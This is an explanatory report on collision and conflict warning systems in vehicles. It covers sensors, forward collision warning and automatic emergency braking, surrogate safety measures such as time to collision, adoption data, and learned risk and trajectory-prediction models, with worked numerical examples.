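# Collision and conflict warning systems for intelligent vehicles: how they predict danger, what they advise, and the safety evidence

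## What is a collision warning system?

A collision warning system is a set of sensors and software in a vehicle that estimates whether the vehicle is about to hit something and, if so, alerts the driver. It is a type of driver assistance system, a class of products that warn, brake or steer while a human remains responsible for the driving. Engineers call the vehicle that carries the system the ego vehicle. The two best-known features are forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver to a possible collision ahead but does not brake, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which starts braking by itself, or strengthens the driver's braking, when a collision is near. Carmakers usually sell the two together, but because they do different jobs, evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

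### From sensor to brake

A driver is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) on a straight, dry road, 40 metres behind another car moving at the same speed. The driver looks down at a phone just as the car ahead begins to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop. The car ahead will stop in four seconds, after travelling another 40 metres. If the driver behind does nothing, their car will cover 80 metres in that time and hit the stopped car at full speed.

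Hard braking, at about 8 metres per second squared, would stop the ego vehicle in 25 metres. To stop in time it must therefore begin within 2.75 seconds of the moment the other car started to slow. Suppose the driver needs a second and a half to look up, understand the scene and press the pedal. The alert then has to sound within the first 1.25 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by only about four metres and the car ahead is just 14 mph slower than the ego vehicle. (The sums ignore the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force, so the real margin is thinner.)

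A warning system must complete five stages in that time. The first is sensing, in which sensors measure the gap and the closing speed many times a second, and software groups the measurements into objects and tracks each object over time.

The second step is prediction, which depends heavily on the software's assumptions. From the same measurements at 1.25 seconds, the software predicts a collision in almost six seconds if it assumes that both cars will hold their present speeds, but in 2.75 seconds if it accounts for the car ahead still braking.

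Next, the software determines whether to warn the driver, usually by comparing the predicted danger with a threshold. Setting the threshold to trigger earlier gives the driver more time but also causes alarms in encounters that would have ended harmlessly. The fourth stage, the only one the manufacturer does not control, is the driver's response to a tone, a flashing light, or a vibration in the seat or steering wheel.

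AEB, the fifth stage, acts if the driver does not respond. In the example, it can still prevent the crash by braking hard at 2.75 seconds. If it starts half a second later, the cars collide at about 28 mph instead of 45, and the ego vehicle has lost roughly 60% of its kinetic energy. A late warning, unlike late braking, may have no benefit, because the driver may not have time to react.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

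Most measurements come from three types of sensor. Because these have different weaknesses, many manufacturers combine them, which is called sensor fusion.

A camera gives a detailed picture and is the only one of the three sensors that can detect the colour of a traffic light or a lit brake lamp. It is also usually used to find painted lane lines and to tell a cyclist from a signpost. However, a single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it, for instance from how large a car appears in the image and how wide such cars usually are. If the assumed width is 10% too large, a car 40 metres away appears to be 44 metres away. That 4-metre error is as large as the whole change in the gap before the alert was due in the example above. Software can reduce the error by following the image over many frames or by comparing the views of two cameras. Darkness, low sun, fog and a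 dirty lens degrade the picture.

Radar sends out radio waves and picks up their reflections. The delay gives the distance, and the change in frequency (the Doppler effect) gives the closing speed without comparing successive positions. At the 77 gigahertz that automotive radar commonly uses, the 14 mph difference in the example shifts the frequency by about 3,200 cycles per second, which is easy to measure. Radar also works in the dark and loses little performance in rain or fog. However, it measures shape and angle poorly. A conventional unit returns a sparse set of reflections, in which a stopped car can resemble a bridge or a metal sign. Designers of earlier systems often discarded stationary reflections so that cars would not brake for bridges and signs. Pedestrians reflect radar weakly. The Doppler effect captures only motion towards or away from the sensor, so a car crossing at right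 angles produces very little frequency shift.

Lidar works like radar but uses laser light instead of radio waves. It times the return of each pulse, about a quarter of a microsecond for an object 40 metres away, and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, typically accurate to a few centimetres, by day or night. Most units do not measure speed directly, and heavy rain, snow, fog and road spray scatter the beam, but cost has been a larger obstacle. Lidar is common on robotaxis and on some newer cars, particularly in China, but most of the vehicles that produced the safety evidence to date relied on cameras, radar or both. Many cars also have ultrasonic sensors in their bumpers, which reach only a few metres and are used for parking.

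### The families of warning

Forward collision is only one of the dangers that these systems address. The table sets out the main families.

| Family | What triggers it | Crash it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | The ego vehicle closes too fast on a vehicle ahead | Front-to-rear crashes |
| Pedestrian | A person is in the ego vehicle's path or about to enter it | Striking someone on foot |
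| Lane departure | The ego vehicle drifts over a lane line without a turn signal | Running off the road, head-on crashes, sideswipes |
| Blind spot | A vehicle is alongside, where the mirrors do not show it | Lane-change crashes |
| Rear cross-traffic | A vehicle approaches from the side while the ego vehicle reverses | Backing crashes in car parks and driveways |
| Intersection | A vehicle crosses or turns across the ego vehicle's path | Side-impact and turning crashes |

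Most of these systems come in one version that only warns and another that acts, and their names are easy to confuse. Lane departure warning makes a noise or shakes the wheel. Lane keeping assistance steers the car back towards its lane when it drifts, while lane centering steers continuously. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) also brakes for people on foot. PARTS's *2021 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance (ADAS) Systems* (2022) defines blind spot warning as a system that notifies the driver of any vehicle in the blind spot and, in some versions, gives a second warning if the driver then switches on the turn signal.

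Intersections are the hardest of the six. The other vehicle comes from the edge of the sensors' field of view, often from behind a parked van or a building, and whether it is a threat may depend on a turn its driver has not yet begun. AAA, the American motoring association, tested AEB at intersections on four vehicles of the 2026 model year. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that the systems prevented collisions in the standardized scenarios, but three of the four vehicles crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with these difficulties and suggests that a car that brakes well for the vehicle in front may not brake well for one from the side.

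### Fixed rules and learned models

Discussions of "AI" in these systems often leave unclear which parts use it. A fixed rule is a condition or formula that an engineer wrote, such as "warn if the predicted collision is less than so many seconds away". A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs match many examples. Manufacturers seldom publish their software, so only a general description is possible.

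Recognition is the step most likely to use machine learning. A neural network is trained on images in which people have marked the cars, pedestrians and lane lines, and it then finds the same kinds of things in new images. The tracking that follows usually uses conventional mathematics. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where an object should be now and averages that prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the filter predicts a gap of 36.0 metres, the radar measures 36.4 metres and the weights are equal, the new estimate is 36.2 metres.

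An ordinary warning system can predict danger with formulas that assume constant speed or constant braking, like those in the example. Learned trajectory prediction, which forecasts where another road user will be over the next few seconds, is used mainly in automated vehicles and research, as are models that try to predict a crash directly from video. The decision to warn or brake still generally depends on a threshold, partly because engineers can inspect a threshold, test it and explain it afterwards to a regulator or a court.

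Even a sound rule gives no protection if the learned software that feeds it fails to recognise a pedestrian. Crash records that show a benefit from AEB are evidence for this mixture of learned recognition and mostly fixed decisions, not for the newer predictors. The mixture is changing, though. DataM Intelligence's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Market to Reach USD 229.00 Billion by 2035* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the chipmaker Qualcomm and the British company Wayve advanced a production-ready package. It combines Qualcomm's active safety software with Wayve's end-to-end driving model, in which learned software handles every step from sensor data to driving.

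### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by how much of the continuous driving the vehicle does. At Level 0 the human does all of it. A car with FCW and AEB can be Level 0, since a warning or a few seconds of emergency braking is not sustained control. At Level 1 the vehicle handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2, or partial automation, it handles both while the driver must supervise. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering are each Level 1 features, and together they make Level 2 (Counterpoint Research, 2022). A Level 3 vehicle drives itself in limited conditions, but a human must resume driving when it issues a takeover request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human to take over within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle has no such limits. The levels do not measure safety, so a Level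 2 car may have better or worse emergency braking than a Level 0 one.

### How the systems spread

Researchers tested whether ordinary drivers would tolerate the alarms before regulators or buyers took much interest. In 2003 and 2004, General Motors and the University of Michigan lent 11 Buick sedans with forward collision warning (FCW) and adaptive cruise control to 96 drivers. In a larger trial in 2009 and 2010, 108 people each drove one of 16 Honda Accords for 40 days. The cars combined forward, lane-drift, lane-change and curve-speed warnings, which were switched off for the first 12 days for comparison. Automatic braking was already on sale by then. Honda had introduced a version in Japan in 2003, and Volvo followed in 2008 with one for low-speed city traffic.

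The main push for AEB in the United States was a voluntary commitment that 20 carmakers made in 2016. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, brokered it. Each carmaker pledged to put AEB on at least 95% of its cars, SUVs, pickups and vans rated at up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. Stellantis was the last to meet the second target, with its production for the year to August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

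The pledge set a low standard. A system qualified if its warnings met part of NHTSA's timing requirements and it cut the vehicle's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. Both test speeds are well below the 45 mph in the example above. The pledge also had no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a carmaker could in principle have met it while leaving many of its large pickups without AEB. IIHS notes that many current systems perform far better than the pledge required. A stricter federal standard is due in 2029, although NHTSA is seeking to delay it until 2031.

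The best figures on adoption come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation analyzes it. Thirteen carmakers have contributed, and the current participants account for about 90% of new-vehicle sales in the United States, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*, which also associates AEB with 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. In the partnership's data, the share of vehicles with AEB rose from 5% in model year 2015 to 74% in 2020. By model year 2023, the five most common features (FCW, AEB, pedestrian AEB, pedestrian detection warning and lane departure warning) were each on 91% to 94% of vehicles, according to MITRE's *PARTS*. Intersection AEB was on 34%, up more than 12 percentage points in a year, according to McCollum's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

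A newer PARTS report, from November 2026, covers about 139 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2025. According to a press release from the market-research firm DataM Intelligence, FCW and AEB were each fitted to more than 99% of model year 2025 vehicles, 18 of the 24 features studied passed 50%, and Level 2 reached 50%. The Level 2 figure is hard to compare with earlier data. Counterpoint Research put Level 2 at 46.5% of American car sales in the first half of 2022, so either growth has been slow or, perhaps more likely, the two sources define Level 2 or the market differently. Worldwide, 66% of vehicles had some form of driver assistance or automation in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94 Percent by 2035* (2026).

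The American percentages are for new vehicles, and cars stay on the road for a long time. In Europe, about 132 million vehicles are expected to have some driver assistance features by the end of 2026, according to S&P Global Mobility figures in Collision Repair Mag's *Complications Ahead*. That is roughly three in ten vehicles in use there.

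## How is the danger of a collision measured?

To decide whether to warn, a system needs a number that tracks how close the ego vehicle is to a crash. Crash records cannot supply this number because crashes are rare and crash reports leave out near misses. *PRISMA* (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023) reports that American drivers had about 1.3 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in 2018. Researchers instead study traffic conflicts, encounters in which two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction. They describe each conflict with a surrogate safety measure, a number that is computed from the road users' movement and stands in for crash risk.

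### Conflicts in place of crashes

In 1972 Hayward proposed time to collision (TTC) as a "scale of danger" for telling near misses from routine encounters. TTC is the number of seconds until impact if both road users keep their present speed and course. Hydén's Swedish Traffic Conflicts Technique (1987) uses a similar measure in the field. Trained observers at a junction watch for someone braking or swerving to avoid another road user. They estimate that person's speed and distance from the point where the two would have met, and divide the distance by the speed. For example, a driver who starts braking from 10 metres per second when 12 metres short of a cyclist's path would otherwise have reached it in 1.2 seconds. The observers use that time and the speed to class the conflict as serious or slight.

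Hydén arranged encounters in a pyramid, with undisturbed passages at the base, conflicts of growing severity above them and crashes at the top. Near the top, there were about 11 near-crashes for each crash in a project that put instruments in 100 American cars in the early 2000s. Its database holds 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, according to *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024). The pyramid is useful for safety work only if the relation between its layers is stable enough for counts of near misses to be informative about crashes.

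### The basic measures

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), 40 metres behind a car travelling at 15 metres per second. In the formulas below, v is the ego vehicle's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead and s is the gap between their bumpers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | s / (v − u) | 40 / 10 = 4.0 s | Both cars hold their speed |
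| Time headway | s / v | 40 / 25 = 1.6 s | None about the leader's speed |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) | (v − u)² / 2s | 100 / 80 = 1.25 m/s² | The leader holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes steadily from now |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Time the second road user enters the shared area, minus the time the first one left it | Undefined, since the paths do not cross | None, because it describes what happened |

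Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now. (Strictly, headway runs from front bumper to front bumper, and many engineers call the version in the table the time gap.)

The DRAC is 1.25 metres per second squared because the ego vehicle has to shed 10 metres per second of closing speed within 40 metres. If it brakes steadily, its average closing speed is half the initial one, so it has eight seconds, and 10 divided by 8 is 1.25. Dividing by the TTC of 4.0 seconds instead is an easy mistake that doubles the answer. This braking is about a sixth as hard as in the opening example of this report, and most drivers would barely notice it. But DRAC measures risk only when it is compared with the deceleration the brakes and road allow, as de Gelder and colleagues point out. On ice a car may manage only about 1 metre per second squared, so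 needing 1.25 would mean a crash.

### Where time to collision fails

If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, 20 metres apart, the gap is not closing, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero. The only sign of possible danger is the headway of 0.8 seconds.

The leader then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The follower travels 37.5 metres during that delay, before it starts to slow. Once braking, both cars take the same distance to stop, so the follower needs a gap of 37.5 metres but has only 20. The cars collide just under three seconds after the leader begins to brake, with a speed difference of 9 metres per second (20 mph).

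TTC falls during this sequence, but late. One second after the leader starts to brake, TTC has dropped from infinity to 2.8 seconds. A driver who is alerted at that moment and needs another 1.5 seconds to respond reaches the brake pedal less than a tenth of a second before impact.

Modified time to collision takes account of acceleration, so it gives 2.6 seconds instead of infinity as soon as the leader brakes. While both cars are still cruising, it is infinite too. The situation is already dangerous because the leader might brake, but neither version of TTC includes that possibility.

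### The stopping-distance rule

The remedy is to assume that the lead vehicle immediately brakes as hard as it can, and to check whether the ego vehicle could still stop behind it. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule from the equations of motion. Let d be the maximum deceleration either car can achieve and r the delay before the ego vehicle's brakes act.

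- The leader stops after u² / 2d.
- The ego vehicle travels v × r during the delay and then v² / 2d under braking.
- The gap left when both have stopped is s + u² / 2d − v × r − v² / 2d.

If that final gap is zero or less, a collision is possible. The system should therefore warn when

s ≤ v × r + (v² − u²) / 2d.

For two cars at the same speed the last term is zero, which leaves the 37.5 metres found above. In the first example, with the leader at 15 metres per second, the rule requires 37.5 + 33.3 = 70.8 metres. The ego vehicle has only 40, so the rule triggers a warning even though very light braking would be enough if the leader kept a constant speed. At equal speeds the rule triggers a warning whenever the headway is shorter than the assumed delay. A driver who usually follows one second behind the next car would therefore get continuous warnings if the designer had assumed a delay of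 1.5 seconds.

The rule assumes that the cars travel in a straight line and can brake equally hard, that the ego vehicle holds its speed until its brakes act, and that the designer knows the delay and the grip of the road. An error in any of these assumptions can make the required gap wrong. If a wet surface cuts the available deceleration from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, the required gap in the first example grows from 71 to 88 metres. If the delay is 1 second instead of 1.5, the gap shrinks from 71 to 58 metres.

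Equal braking also makes it safe to check only the final positions, because the gap is then smallest once both cars have stopped. A follower that can brake harder than the leader could hit it while braking, even if its calculated stopping position is behind the leader's. To detect such collisions, Li and colleagues also solve for the earliest moment at which the cars touch.

### Crossing and turning paths

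These measures all describe one car following another. At a junction there may be no vehicle ahead, and the gap along the lane means little. Two-dimensional TTC instead projects each vehicle's outline forward, accounting for its heading and steering, and finds the first moment at which the outlines overlap.

In simulations by Li and colleagues, the ordinary formula for time to collision (TTC) could differ from a fuller three-dimensional calculation by 300% when TTC was above 1.5 seconds, and by about 20% when it was below. Even a 20% error matters because 1.5 seconds is a common cut-off for a serious conflict, so the error can misclassify encounters near that value.

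Even a perfect two-dimensional TTC does not detect near misses. Suppose the ego vehicle is 45 metres from a crossing point and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 3.0 seconds. Another car, crossing at 10 metres per second, must travel 28 metres to clear the point, which takes 2.8 seconds. The cars' outlines never overlap, so TTC is infinite, even though the cars miss by only 0.2 seconds. If the other car were travelling at 9 metres per second, it would still be in the way when the ego vehicle arrived, and TTC would be 3.0 seconds.

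Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving a shared area and a second vehicle reaching it, so a near miss might have a PET of 0.2 seconds. PET can be measured only after the second vehicle arrives, which is too late to trigger a warning about that encounter. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) stress this limit in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and recommend observed PET for monitoring junctions. A warning system needs a predicted version, often called time advantage, which estimates both vehicles' arrival times from their current speeds and is subject to errors in those estimates.

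*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) extends DRAC by defining danger as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would avoid the collision. DRAC considers only braking, so it can overstate the danger when a slight swerve would be enough. The newer measure, in this simple form, can understate the danger because it does not check whether the adjacent lane is free.

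### From near misses to crash frequency

A measure for each encounter does not yet give the number of crashes to expect. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, offers a way to get there. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, apply it to a main road in Miami ("COR" is crash-occurrence risk). They divide recorded traffic into short windows and keep only the smallest two-dimensional TTC in each. They reverse the sign, so that the most dangerous value is the largest, and fit the generalized extreme value distribution:

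G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ sets where the values centre, σ how widely they spread, and ξ how quickly the tail thins. A crash corresponds to a TTC of zero, so the probability of a crash in one window is 1 − G(0). Adding up these probabilities across all windows and dividing by the observation time gives an expected crash frequency.

The method can estimate how often crashes happen from many harmless encounters, even if no crash was recorded, but the estimate is very sensitive to ξ. With invented but plausible values of μ = −3 seconds, σ = 0.8 and ξ = −0.2, the formula gives about one crash per 1,000 windows. Changing ξ to −0.25 lowers this to one in 65,000, and at −0.3 a crash becomes impossible under the formula. A fit to a modest sample can easily leave ξ uncertain by that much.

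The Miami data come from self-driving test cars, and the people who compiled them deliberately favoured unusual and busy scenes, so the results do not describe average traffic. The model scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on a standard test of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Anis and colleagues caution that its output measures the risk of extreme conflicts and is not a prediction of observed crashes.

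Li and colleagues cite several studies that found a statistically significant association between conflicts and crashes, and de Gelder and colleagues cite others in which extreme value estimates successfully predicted crash frequency. This evidence is enough to conclude that near misses are relevant to crashes, but it is weaker support for any particular forecast. Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two counts would rise together even if conflicts only reflected traffic volume. A more demanding test would predict crashes at new sites from conflicts alone, compare the predictions with several years of crash records, and check whether they are more accurate than a forecast based on traffic volume.

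The number of crashes per conflict could also change when something affects drivers' attention, such as a new phone or a new warning system, because somebody usually reacted in time in a near miss, while in many crashes nobody did. A warning system that halves the number of conflicts may therefore not halve the number of crashes. De Gelder and colleagues make a related criticism, that an extreme value estimate does not account for changes in driver behaviour.

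### Measures learned from ordinary driving

The same value can indicate different levels of danger in different situations. A TTC of three seconds may be dangerous between cars on a motorway but normal when a driver slows towards a junction. Cyclists often cross with a PET of two seconds, which would be risky for cars. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each situation, but they soon need many thresholds. Alternatively, they can use recordings to learn the normal spacing in each situation and treat unusually small spacing as a conflict, which requires no crash data.

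In 2024, Jiao and colleagues built a measure of conflict intensity from drone recordings of lane changes on German highways. Their model takes the speeds, lengths, headings and relative position of two vehicles and estimates the distribution of distances that drivers normally keep in that situation. If F is the share of comparable encounters that are closer than a given encounter, then (1 − F)^n is the probability that none of n comparable encounters would be closer. The intensity is the largest n for which that probability stays above one half. For example, an encounter closer than 96% of comparable encounters has an F of 0.04 and an intensity of about 17.

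The measure was tested on 66 near-crashes from the 100-car project, recorded in another country more than a decade earlier. A warning counted as a success if it came in the last three seconds before the vehicles were closest, and as a false alarm if it came in the first three seconds of the recording. Each measure was evaluated at its best threshold.

| Measure | Near-crashes detected (of 66) | False alarms |
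|---|---|---|
| Learned measure (intensity 17) | 63 | 3 |
| TTC (4.2 s) | 62 | 0 |
| DRAC (0.45 m/s²) | 61 | 5 |
| Share of stopping distance (0.52) | 38 | 17 |

TTC, a formula from 1972, did about as well as the learned model, and arguably better, but most of the events were rear-end conflicts, which suit TTC. The share of stopping distance, which divides the gap by the distance the follower needs to stop, did badly, probably because it treats the car ahead as stationary. All the thresholds were tuned on the same 66 events, so each row somewhat overstates how well the measure performs.

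The learned measure differed far more from TTC in lane changes. In 13,364 lane changes, the two methods together flagged 750 conflicts, 665 of them flagged only by the learned measure and 18 only by TTC. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned measure has wider coverage. That surely explains some of the difference, since TTC ignores a car alongside that is not on a collision course. But the recordings don't label which situations were dangerous, so nobody can tell how many of the 665 deserved a warning.

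*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with the Generalized Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM). GSSM uses a neural network and much more driving data, and can include conditions such as the road surface. In the paper's tests, it was more accurate and gave more timely warnings than existing measures in rear-end, merging and crossing encounters.

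The main objection to both models is that unusual and dangerous are different things. Two cars may be oddly close in a slow, harmless manoeuvre. Conversely, if most drivers on a road tailgate, a model trained there will learn that tailgating is normal. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, respond by bringing crashes back into the training. Nobody can say that a given moment carried a 7% risk, but it is often clear which of two moments was worse. They generate about 10,000 such pairs for each training run, in three ways:

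- A later moment in a crash or near-crash ranks above an earlier one.
- A moment from a dangerous event ranks above one from normal driving.
- An altered copy of a moment, in which the researchers have shortened the gap or raised the closing speed, ranks above the original.

A small neural network then gives each moment a risk score, R. The probability that moment a is riskier than moment b is 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))), so a moment that scores one point higher than another has a 73% probability of being the riskier of the two. Training adjusts the network until its scores reproduce the rankings.

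The team compared this model with four others on the 100-car data, and then on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study whose data were not used to train the model. In the table, discrimination is the average share of safe sequences without a false alarm when the system detects at least 90% of the dangerous ones. Lead time is the longest average advance warning the system gives while at least 90% of its warnings are correct.

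| Measure | 100-car: discrimination | 100-car: lead time | SHRP2: discrimination | SHRP2: lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 3.29 s | 52.0% | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 84.0% | 2.94 s | 44.2% | 0.75 s |
| Emergency index (evasive braking needed) | 83.9% | 3.45 s | 45.0% | 2.09 s |
| GSSM | 82.8% | 3.49 s | 76.5% | 2.63 s |
| Ordinal model | 97.1% | 4.32 s | 85.9% | 5.96 s |

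The SHRP2 columns are more informative because the ordinal model had trained on other events from the 100-car project. The formulas perform much worse on SHRP2, while both learned measures still perform well. Two-dimensional TTC apparently caught fewer than 80% of the SHRP2 crashes at every threshold, perhaps because in many of them the projected paths did not meet until very late. Its score on the 66 near-crashes was nearly perfect, so TTC's reputation seems to depend heavily on which events a researcher picks.

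The advantage over GSSM is less clear. At 90% recall on SHRP2, the two had almost identical precision (93.7%), even though GSSM learned without any crash examples. A warning six seconds ahead is also not clearly better than one three seconds ahead, because the driver may not see a threat yet and may dismiss the alert. Precision would also be lower in daily use, because nearly all real driving is safe, whereas the 100-car set contains 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones.

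The older formulas may still be useful. Li and colleagues used the same rankings to weight a combination of time advantage, the emergency index and GSSM, and its discrimination on the 100-car data reached 96.5%, nearly as high as the new network's. An engineer can see how much weight each measure has in that combination, which is much harder with a network trained from scratch.

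## How do models predict where other road users will go?

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to drive straight through a junction while an oncoming car slows down, perhaps to turn across its path. The cars may collide if the other driver turns without yielding. The oncoming car's speed and course are nearly the same whether the driver yields or turns, so time to collision (TTC) cannot distinguish the two cases. An early warning needs a trajectory prediction, usually one that gives several possible paths and their probabilities.

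### Physics, manoeuvres and learned models

The simplest method assumes that road users will keep moving as they are now. A constant-speed forecast needs no training data and works well over about half a second, but its error grows with the square of time once a driver brakes. If a car slows at 3 metres per second squared, the forecast puts it 1.5 metres too far along the road after one second and 13.5 metres too far after three.

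Manoeuvre-based methods first estimate what the driver intends, choosing from a short list such as keeping the lane or changing it, and then attach a typical path to each option. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) estimates the intention with a Bayesian filter, which revises a probability with each new observation. Suppose the filter starts with a 10% chance of a lane change, and the car then drifts towards the line, which is four times as likely before a lane change as otherwise. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%, and a second independent observation of the same strength raises it to 64%. These methods are weak when a driver does something that isn't on the list, such as swerving around a pothole or stopping halfway through a turn.

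A learned predictor has no such list. It derives the possible paths from recordings of a very large number of encounters.

### Inside a learned predictor

Most current predictors have an encoder and a decoder, a design that *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes in general form. The input is a short history of every tracked road user (position, speed, heading, size and type) and usually a map made of line segments that mark lanes and crossings. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, a model receives 11 frames of history (about one second) and must forecast the next 80 (eight seconds). The training set has 486,995 such scenes, according to *UniMotion* (2026).

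The encoder turns each history into a list of numbers (128 in Zhou and colleagues' model) that summarises how the road user has been moving. Training determines what each number represents.

Road users react to one another, so the model then has to combine these lists. One way is a graph, in which each road user is a node and a line connects any two that are close together. For each node, the network computes a score s for every neighbour and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

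weight of neighbour j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The node's new list is a weighted sum of its neighbours' lists. Engineers call this weighting "attention". A second round carries information one vehicle further, so the forecast for a car can reflect braking two vehicles ahead. Some models skip the graph and compute a weight for every pair of vehicles. This takes more computing, since 80 vehicles need 6,400 weights, compared with 640 if each has eight neighbours.

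Finally, the decoder produces a fixed number of possible paths, often six, each with a score for how likely it is. It produces several because the single path with the smallest average squared error is the average of the likely paths, which can be one that no driver would take. If half the drivers at a fork go left and half go right, for example, the average path leads into the barrier between the two roads.

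### Learning several futures from one

Each recording contains only the path the driver took, not the others the driver could have taken. The usual solution is winner-take-all training, which compares all the predicted paths with the real one and adjusts only the closest, so the other predictions can cover other manoeuvres.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that this method produces poor probabilities. They show that it closely resembles K-means, which divides data into clusters around central points. The method covers a wide range of behaviour but splits common behaviour into many nearly identical paths. Suppose a car goes straight with probability 0.7 and turns with probability 0.3. If the model splits going straight into seven similar paths at 0.1 each, the single turning path ranks first at 0.3, although the car is less likely to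 turn.

Many models generate 64 paths and keep five or six, so keeping the highest-scoring ones can discard most of the probability. Wu and colleagues instead merge nearby paths and add up their probabilities, which made forecasts more accurate without retraining. Zhou and colleagues generate the paths in sequence, so that later ones can avoid duplicating earlier ones. They do not require the scores to add up to one because they consider a ranking sufficient for planning the ego vehicle's route, but a collision probability cannot be calculated from a ranking alone.

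### How far off is a forecast?

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 metres at four successive steps, its ADE is 1.5 metres and its FDE is 3.0 metres. When a model outputs several paths, benchmarks usually score only the best one. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best path ends too far from the actual final position. *HiMAP* (2026) uses a limit of two metres, while Waymo's limit varies with the situation.

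Zhou and colleagues report these results for their models, each with six forecasts per case:

| Benchmark | ADE (best of six) | FDE (best of six) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, one road user at a time | 0.63 m | 1.26 m | 14% |
| Waymo 2024, one road user at a time | 0.53 m | 1.08 m | 12% |
| Waymo 2025, interacting road users together | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 38% |

The last row, the winning entry in Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, is the most relevant to collision warning because a conflict involves at least two road users and a forecast has to be right about both at once. Even with six attempts, the winner failed to do this in more than a third of cases, compared with 78% for a simple baseline.

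A model can also have a low average error and still miss the rare manoeuvres that matter. Suppose that 95 of 100 oncoming cars go straight and five turn across the ego vehicle's path. Model A always predicts "straight", and is off by 0.3 metres for the 95 and by 8 metres for the five, so its ADE is 0.69 metres. Model B predicts every turn, but is off by 0.8 metres for all 100 cars. Model A gets the better score even though it misses every car that could cause a crash. Scoring only the best of six predicted paths creates a further problem, because a model gets full credit for a correct path even if it gave that path a probability of 1%.

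The measures can conflict. When Zhou and colleagues changed their training method to favour coverage, the miss rate improved from 15.0% to 14.6% but ADE worsened from 0.556 to 0.570 metres. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that a lower ADE did not necessarily help a planner steer through recorded pedestrian traffic. The planner succeeded more often when the predicted uncertainty matched the actual errors, although its routes became somewhat longer and slower.

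### From predicted paths to a collision probability

Let p be the probability of each predicted path and c the chance of a collision if the other road user takes it. The total is the sum of p × c over all the paths. In the junction example, the oncoming car yields with probability 0.7, leaving a collision chance of 0.02, or turns with probability 0.3, in which case the chance is 0.6:

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.014 + 0.18 = 0.194

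Nearly all the danger comes from the less likely path. A system that considered only the more likely path would estimate the risk at 2% instead of 19%.

The values of c come from uncertainty about the exact position and timing along each path. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) defines a collision as any moment when the rectangular outlines of the two vehicles overlap while the ego vehicle follows its planned path. Random sampling is one way to estimate the chance of this. In a test with a stationary obstacle, *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) draws 500 complete trajectories from the forecast and counts those that come within two metres of the obstacle. The vehicle brakes if their share exceeds a threshold. With 500 samples, an estimate near 0.6 has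 a standard error of about two percentage points, but if the true risk is 1 in 500, 37% of runs contain no trajectory that comes within two metres.

Each sample needs to be a whole trajectory. Suppose the same 5% of sampled trajectories touch the obstacle at nine successive time steps. The collision risk is 5%, but treating the steps as independent would give 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

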